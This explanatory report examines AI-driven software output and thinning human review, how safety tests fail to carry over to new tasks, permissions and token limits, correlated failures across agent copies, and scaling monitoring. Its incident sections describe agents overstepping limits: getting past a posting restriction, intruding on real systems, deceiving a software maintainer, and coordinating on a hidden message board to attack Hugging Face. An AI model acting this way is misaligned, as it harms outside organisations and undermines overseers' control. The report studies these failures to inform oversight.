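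It is less certain how much of this AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came in newer code. In projects that began before 2022, AI raised output by only 12%, which was also not statistically significant. Many of the systems that banks, hospitals and governments depend on date from well before 2022.

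Reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the volume of code also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before the target, and 99 of them had no human review, about nine times as many as before.

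He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat. Reversals are a crude measure, though, because they miss undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have been right that automated review was good enough for many changes, but it had less evidence from humans to judge whether it was.

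*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in a wider set of open-source AI projects, from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Review may therefore weaken most where a few people direct a lot of automated work.

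Not all of the extra code becomes extra software, either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including autonomous agents, increased their commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. New apps became more common in several of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

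They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If code *X* and human effort *H* count equally, the output of one stage is

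*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose both start at 1. Raising *X* to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises *Y* by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. The example assumes equal weights for simplicity and leaves out the help AI gives with some later stages, so it shows only how the bottleneck works. The limit would loosen if models wrote code that needed less review, or if companies chose to review less of it.

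Demirer and colleagues could only measure quality indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies build for their own use. An internal tool that saves a thousand employees an hour a week would not appear in an app store.

### Do high-stakes uses spread slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are most dangerous. An organisation can't easily tell how a complex model will fail in its own setting, and regulators often require evidence before they allow its use. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's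 tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. If they are right, society will usually have time to find such failures before a system spreads widely.

Much of the evidence fits their argument. Only about a fifth of US firms use AI, few organisations are scaling agents in manufacturing, and the gains at He and colleagues' company were smallest in old code. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracked 12 signs that AI might be transforming the economy and, as of May, found no evidence of such a transformation in seven.

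Software is the clearest exception to slow adoption. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates that developers were using coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, about a year after such agents first became common. At He and colleagues' company, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by April. When the volume of code grew, the company relaxed human review, one of the checks that might have slowed the spread of errors. Developers of hospital and power-grid systems reuse code from ordinary projects, so a flaw can reach those systems without anyone there deciding to adopt AI. This risk remains even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, most software isn't safety-critical and programmers can usually reverse a bad change.

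Governments can also move quickly when their leaders want to. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which offered commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. Most of them could use it for office work such as drafting and research. That is very different from letting a model choose a target, so the launch is weak evidence against the claim about safety-critical uses. It does show that a single decision can give a very large institution access to AI at once. Staff who have the tool may then start using it for more serious work before anyone has approved that use.

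The slow-diffusion argument is also weaker for upgrades than for first adoption. Once an organisation has connected its data, trained its staff and approved an agent, it can often replace the underlying model by changing a setting. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said it was adding GPT-6 Astra to the product on the day the model launched. OpenAI left Astra off by default for its large business customers, so their administrators had to enable it. Without a step like that, an organisation that spent a year approving one model could be switched to a much more capable one the next day.

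## Do safety tests still hold when a system gets a new task or more computing power?

An organisation that switches its approved agent to a new model, or gives it a new job, usually relies on tests from before the change. Those tests showed how the system behaved under particular conditions, including the tasks, tools, permissions and token limit that the testers chose. Redeployment changes some of those conditions, so the results still hold only to the extent that the changes don't affect behaviour.

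Some changes obviously don't affect whether a safety test still holds. If a company that uses AI agents to find flaws in code renames its code folders, the agents will almost certainly behave as before. If it gives them passwords to live servers, the old test results are of little use, because no agent in the test had a password to misuse. Most changes fall between these two, and developers can't yet tell whether a change will affect the results by inspecting a model's weights. They have to judge which conditions matter or test again.

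### A different mix of cases

Distribution shift is a change in the mix of cases a system handles. It can raise the system's average failure rate even if the system handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose the flaw-finding agents exceed their permissions in 0.1% of ordinary jobs and 5% of jobs on live servers. If 1% of the test jobs involve live servers, the agents exceed their permissions in about 0.15% of tests. If the company moves them to a team where half the jobs involve live servers, that rate rises to 2.55%, about 17 times as high.

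A test record with no failures can hide the same problem. If the agents complete 1,000 independent test jobs without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that they fail less than about 0.3% of the time on that mix of jobs. But only ten of those jobs involve live servers, so for live servers alone, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The shift can also start in another system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that buys AI tools from several vendors. One tool estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first tool's vendor retrains it on newer patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. A given risk score now describes a different group of patients from the one the ward tool's developers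 validated it on, so the ward tool's alarms may become less reliable even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

### A goal that fitted only the training

A system may also stay competent in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

Suppose the company trains its flaw-finder on a closed network where every machine is a permitted target. An agent that tries to break into everything it can reach will earn the same rewards and test results there as one that tries to break into only what the owner permits. On a real network, where some machines belong to customers, the indiscriminate agent would attack those too, and its skill would make it more dangerous.

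The company could add forbidden machines to the training and the tests, and penalise any attempt to enter them. This works only for differences that somebody thinks of beforehand, and a new task can expose one that nobody anticipated.

An agent with the right goal could do the same harm if it has the wrong information, such as instructions that list a customer's machine as a practice target. Wrong information and a badly learned goal can look identical from outside, but correct instructions would fix the first, while the second probably requires more training.

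### More tokens for the same model

A safety test's result also depends on the token limit, because the same model can do more with a larger one. An agent can use the extra tokens to correct its mistakes or make more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40%. Success is easy to recognise when the task is to break into a computer.

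In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how agents' success on cyber tasks changes with the number of tokens they can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would show about 17.5% success.

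Later results from AISI's *More compute, more capability* express this as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success on cybersecurity tasks, the most capable models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Small token limits cut off long tasks before short ones. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would run out on any task that takes a person more than about 1 hour 40 minutes, however capable the model is. A failure in such a test may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens.

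Newer models also make better use of large token limits, so tests with small limits can hide progress. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. That increase in growth rate would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

The gains vary much more outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators normally allow on five public tests. The table shows the average gain compared with the usual token limit, or with the highest usual limit where evaluators use different ones.

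| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Larger limit in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

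The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks were small partly because the usual token limits are already generous. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. On HealthBench, even the usual limit of 16,000 tokens captured nearly all of the possible gain. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and least where feedback is weak.

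McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its submitted answers was right. A user who can't tell which answer is right would get less out of the model than these scores suggest.

For a test run at a small limit, the score is a lower bound whenever it would still be rising at a higher one. Testers can check this by comparing the score *y* at the limit with the score at half the limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

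growth = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which gives the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything under 1 point as weak growth. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the result is about 10 points, so the test has stopped too early.

Money is a fairly small obstacle to better testing. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000. Time may be harder to save. Extra chips don't shorten a single long run, so testing how an agent behaves over a week of continuous work would take about a week.

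A developer could limit customers to the number of tokens that its testers used. The limit would be easy to enforce on a single request, but a customer could save an agent's notes and continue the job in a new session. Nobody can enforce a limit on people who have the model's weights and their own chips. Even tests that use very many tokens may not show the most a system can do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated attacks at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that.

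### Incidents in July and August 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed cases in which agents acted in ways the people running them had not expected. All the cases came from internal use or testing, and the agents in Anthropic's and AISI's tests lacked some of the safeguards of public products. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often public products misbehave, but they show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the conditions it runs under.

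OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it and saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only inside the company, but a public project's guidelines called for posting them on the project's site. The model followed the guidelines and got past a restriction to do so. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions, which is partly why the restrictions had seemed adequate.

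OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt it. In a replay of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but they are OpenAI's own account, and tests built from past failures are better at catching those failures again than at catching new kinds.

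In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped to run the tests.

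Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed them until the July review. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach hadn't noticed them either.

Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and mostly blames the false information about the setting, which led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning but continued. In two of those runs, it had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these weren't controlled comparisons, so they can't establish that newer models are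 safer. A controlled test could measure whether a model stops when evidence contradicts the description of the setting in its instructions.

In AISI's case, disclosed in August, the internet access was deliberate. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs, that went beyond the test's scope and were directed against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

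Agents went out of scope in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth, and in one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, which may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but agents also went out of scope in runs without that error.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The kind of task and level of access were familiar, but the models were more capable. An organisation runs a similar risk if its supplier upgrades its agent overnight and the old permissions stay in place. An upgrade can also make an agent worse at some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

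### When a new use legally requires a new assessment

Some rules require a new assessment when a system's use changes. The EU's AI Act places its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, on the provider. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the law's requirements for its intended purpose.

Article 25 of the Act can make a customer the provider. Suppose a company licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks CVs. In Schnurr's analysis of this example, the company takes on the provider's duties because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

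The original developer knows most about how the system fails. Under amendments from July 2026, it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, according to *Article 25* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If most developers do this, the companies that most need the information may not get it.

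The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the same amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a company that turns a chat system into a recruiting tool can start using it without the conformity assessment the Act will later require.

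Article 25 works best when a company makes a definite decision about what an AI system is for. How the rule applies is less clear when HR staff use a general assistant to compare candidates but rank them by hand. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to agents, because an agent with access to a company's systems might start contributing to high-risk work that no one assigned to it.

Raising a system's token limit may fall outside the rule too, since it doesn't change what the system is for. If the system is already high-risk, Article 25 also covers a "substantial modification", and a higher limit might count as one. Schnurr discusses a similar uncertainty about customers who change a recruiting tool's settings without altering its code or data.

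Under one legal test, described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model can create a legally "new" model if the modification uses a third as much compute as the original training. For the model with 200 billion active weights in the earlier example, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples took 1.2 × 10¹⁹, a millionth as many. A small amount of training can therefore prepare a model for a very different job while staying far below this threshold.

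The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of the ward alarm might get permission to retrain it every year on data from recent patients, if each version passes agreed accuracy tests.

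This puts part of the checking before the change, so a routine update needn't wait for a regulator. It helps much less with a new use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other modifications can still require a new application. Planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use, according to Greenlight Guru's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a software vendor's summary of a related FDA draft. A plan for one device also may not cover its effects on others. In Schnurr's hospital, the risk tool's retraining followed a plan declared in advance but could still disrupt the ward alarms.

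### Testing for many uses in advance

A general-purpose model has too many uses to assess one by one. Developers can reply that they don't need to, because broad testing before release covers many uses at once and a gradual release reveals what the tests missed.

Broad testing works particularly well for ruling out dangerous abilities. If skilled testers give a model good tools and a very large token limit, and it still can't carry out a certain kind of attack, it probably can't do so in an ordinary product with fewer tools and a smaller limit. This is a good reason to test under permissive conditions, as AISI did. The test environment then needs stronger containment than the product would.

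Good behaviour doesn't carry over so easily. An agent that respects its limits when it has few permissions may not do so when it has many. The company could test its agents across a range of conditions and treat any job within that range as covered, but the number of combinations grows fast. Ten programming languages, four levels of permission and three token limits make 120 combinations. Adding five tools that can each be present or absent raises that to 3,840. Testers can only sample these, and they have to assume that the agents will behave as expected in the rest.

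Staged release catches some of the failures that tests miss. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and be able to pause or reverse it. Rare failures take a lot of use to find. If an agent fails once in 10,000 jobs, a first stage of 1,000 jobs has only about a 10% chance of showing the failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 jobs. A hundred agents doing 20 jobs each a day would complete that many in 15 days. The speed of AI helps testers here, as long as monitors or reviewers can recognise a failure when it happens.

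This approach works best when failures are noticed quickly and do little lasting harm. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, during which a developer following a release schedule might have expanded access several times. Some effects also outlast a pause. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's public post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That post shared a useful training method, but if it had leaked private data, withdrawing it would not have made the data private again.

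The early users also need to resemble the later ones. A developer that runs a trial among its own engineers learns little from it about customers who will try to misuse the product.

The flaw-finding company could reasonably rely on its existing tests to move its agents to another code repository, if the agents keep the same read-only access and token limit. It could start with a few agents and have people check their reports. It would need a new evaluation before letting the agents install their own fixes on customers' live servers, because a read-only test can't show how often they would break something, and a customer may not be able to undo the damage.

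## What happens when a fault is copied across many instances?

Suppose the flaw-finding company's new evaluation goes well, and it then uses 1,000 agents to install fixes on customers' live servers. Each agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a server on any day. On average, one server will break per day, whether the agents fail separately or all together. But if they fail together, the company's worst day will be far worse, with up to 1,000 servers broken at once.

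### One failure a day or a thousand at once

If the agents fail independently, there are no more than two failures on most days. If every copy has the same fault and the same event triggers it, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day every agent breaks a server.

| Broken servers in a day | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
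| 1 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 26.1% | 0 |
| 5 to 999 | 0.4% | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

If the company's engineers can repair 20 servers a day, they will easily keep up with independent failures. But after a shared failure, the last customers would wait 50 days for repairs.

Most groups of agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure how closely failures go together with a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for fully shared ones. For *n* agents that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is

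√(*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

In the example, this is about 1 failure if ρ is 0, 10 if ρ is 0.1, and 32 if ρ is 1. The formula multiplies ρ by *n* − 1, so a correlation that hardly matters for ten agents can matter a great deal for a thousand.

Shared faults also give less warning. The company is almost certain to see at least one failure in its first week if failures are independent, but has a 69% chance of seeing none in a year if the fault is fully shared. This weakens the case for relying on a short trial. A hundred agents can complete 30,000 trial jobs in 15 days, but if a fault depends on something that happens to all of them at once, such as a change in software they all use, the company has tested for it on only 15 days.

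### Do models make the same mistakes?

Most research on shared errors compares separately trained models, which are more likely to differ than copies of one model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

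Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than two weaker ones from the same company. Buying from a second supplier may therefore add less protection as models improve.

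Asking many models and taking the majority answer doesn't reliably help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, which could then win the vote.

Different people make the same mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents using 23 models, and also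 found many shared failures. Several versions can still be more reliable than one.

Some of this agreement may only reflect that certain questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues used, allowing for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

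They acknowledge that their method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake that every model makes looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly vanished, then returned as they added models from other developers. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

When a company's 1,000 agents all fail on the same kind of server, the cause may be a weakness peculiar to their model or a job that is too hard for any current model. The damage is the same either way, but using a second model helps only in the first case.

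Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a possible way to choose that second model. They compressed the written replies of 38 models in pairs. If two replies take up much less space compressed together than separately, the models probably share patterns in how they write. On ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs had about half as much overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance). The correction for chance uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions may still explain part of the remaining overlap. Tieman and Markou tested the models without tools, and agents may behave differently.

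### When everyone picks the best tool

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Suppose two companies each check the same public software for flaws. Each has its own method, which catches 85% of them, and the two methods miss flaws independently. A shared AI tool catches 90%, but misses the same flaws for everyone who uses it. Each company would catch more flaws by switching to the tool, but if both switch, the share of flaws that get past both companies rises from 2.25% to 10%. The best arrangement is for only one to switch, which lets through 1.5%, but neither company has a reason to be the one that keeps its own method.

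In hiring, shared faults could shut a person out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so error probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

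Monoculture also has some advantages. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who argue that it can benefit applicants on average, because those the common algorithm favours receive several offers and can choose among them. But monoculture is riskier in security work, because an attacker needs only one flaw that every checker missed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a partly completed software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

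In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the software that sent its orders to the market, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the part of the program that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. They didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in stages for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

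When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop the orders and no procedure for halting the software.

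While trying to find and fix the fault, staff spread it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

An AI developer could repeat several of these mistakes. Like Knight, it has to update many machines, and some may keep an old model, instruction or permission. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with everything that has changed around it. Knight's staged installation didn't reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it didn't arrive until 1 August. A staged release of agents can also miss a fault if nothing triggers it during the release.

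Other parts of the Knight case apply less well to AI agents. Knight's software repeated one simple error, and comparing incoming and outgoing orders could have exposed it. An agent's errors vary and can look like reasonable work. Agents also act much more slowly than Knight's software, which made about 1,500 trades a second, so their supervisors may have more time to respond. But an agent may try to get round an obstacle, whereas Knight's software couldn't look for another way to trade if someone disconnected it.

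### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

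Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show that the company took much longer to recognise what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; its repairs also clear the board |
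| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams had seen early signs. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant those signs were.

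OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how much warning the system would give in the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring.

A shared weakness partly explains what happened. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many copies therefore faced tasks that seemed impossible, and few gave up. But the agents didn't all behave alike, even though they had the same weights. Most never joined the board, and some that found it refused to take part.

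The agents also influenced one another. One had doubts about an unauthorised action but went ahead after another posted an approval. The calculation for the 1,000 server-fixing agents leaves this out because it assumes that they fail from a common cause, not because of one another. Insurers have reason to treat these two kinds of failure separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes between losses that a shared trigger causes in separate deployments and losses that arise when agents interact.

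### Why supervision has to grow with the number of agents

Just establishing what the agents had done took a lot of work. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 15 working weeks to read at 30 seconds each. They also had some 1,300 very long records of individual agents, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

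A small team can still discover a widespread fault by checking a sample. Suppose the company's 1,000 agents each complete 20 jobs a day, and ten reviewers can check 500 of those 20,000 jobs. If a fault affects 1% of the jobs, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected job. The chance is about the same with 10,000 agents, but the reviewers still have to recognise the fault when they see it.

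Sampling does much less to limit the damage. On that first day the fault affects 200 jobs with 1,000 agents and 2,000 jobs with 10,000. If *n* agents each take *r* harmful actions an hour, and it takes *t* hours to notice and stop them, the number of harmful actions is

*n* × *r* × *t*

A company that multiplies its agents by ten therefore has to stop them ten times as fast to keep the damage the same. Sampling is also a poor way to catch rare harmful acts. If one job in 10,000 is dangerous, the 1,000 agents will do two such jobs a day, and the reviewers will see one about every 20 days.

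The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. A thousand agents form about 500,000 possible pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. Isolating agents prevents most of these interactions, but the Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can't assume its isolation works.

Supervision on this scale has to be largely automatic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitoring in stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning and can alert staff. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other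 tool use.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. For the flaw-finding company, 1,000 agents on 32 chips each would need 32,000 chips, and monitoring them at that rate would take another 6,400. If the company had only 32,000 chips, it could run about 830 monitored agents. That is a modest overhead for monitoring every agent, and the percentage needn't rise as the company adds more.

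The figure is a poor guide to OpenAI's total costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure applies to internal research and that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its compute it monitors. The figure also excludes the people who respond to alerts. If the monitors wrongly raise an urgent alert on one job in 2,000, staff will get ten false alarms a day with 1,000 agents and a hundred with 10,000. At half an hour each, a hundred false alarms would take 50 hours of staff time a day. Staff who receive that many may stop taking them seriously, much as Knight's staff overlooked their 97 emails.

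The time people take to respond also limits how quickly a fault can be stopped. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole process could take an hour, which is longer than Knight took to lose its $460 million. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

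Automated monitors can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. Shared weaknesses are a particular concern where AI has taken over work from people, such as reviewing AI-written code. Developers have good reason to use monitors that differ from their agents, and to test those monitors on cases where the agents are known to fail. OpenAI's detectors may have an advantage because they examine the agent's internal activity as well as what it writes, but the company has not yet published enough about them to tell.

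### Correcting every copy at once

A fault shared by 1,000 agents can also be corrected in all of them with one change to their weights, instructions or permissions. If 1,000 human technicians each had a different bad habit, their employer would have to find and correct each habit separately, and some technicians would relapse.

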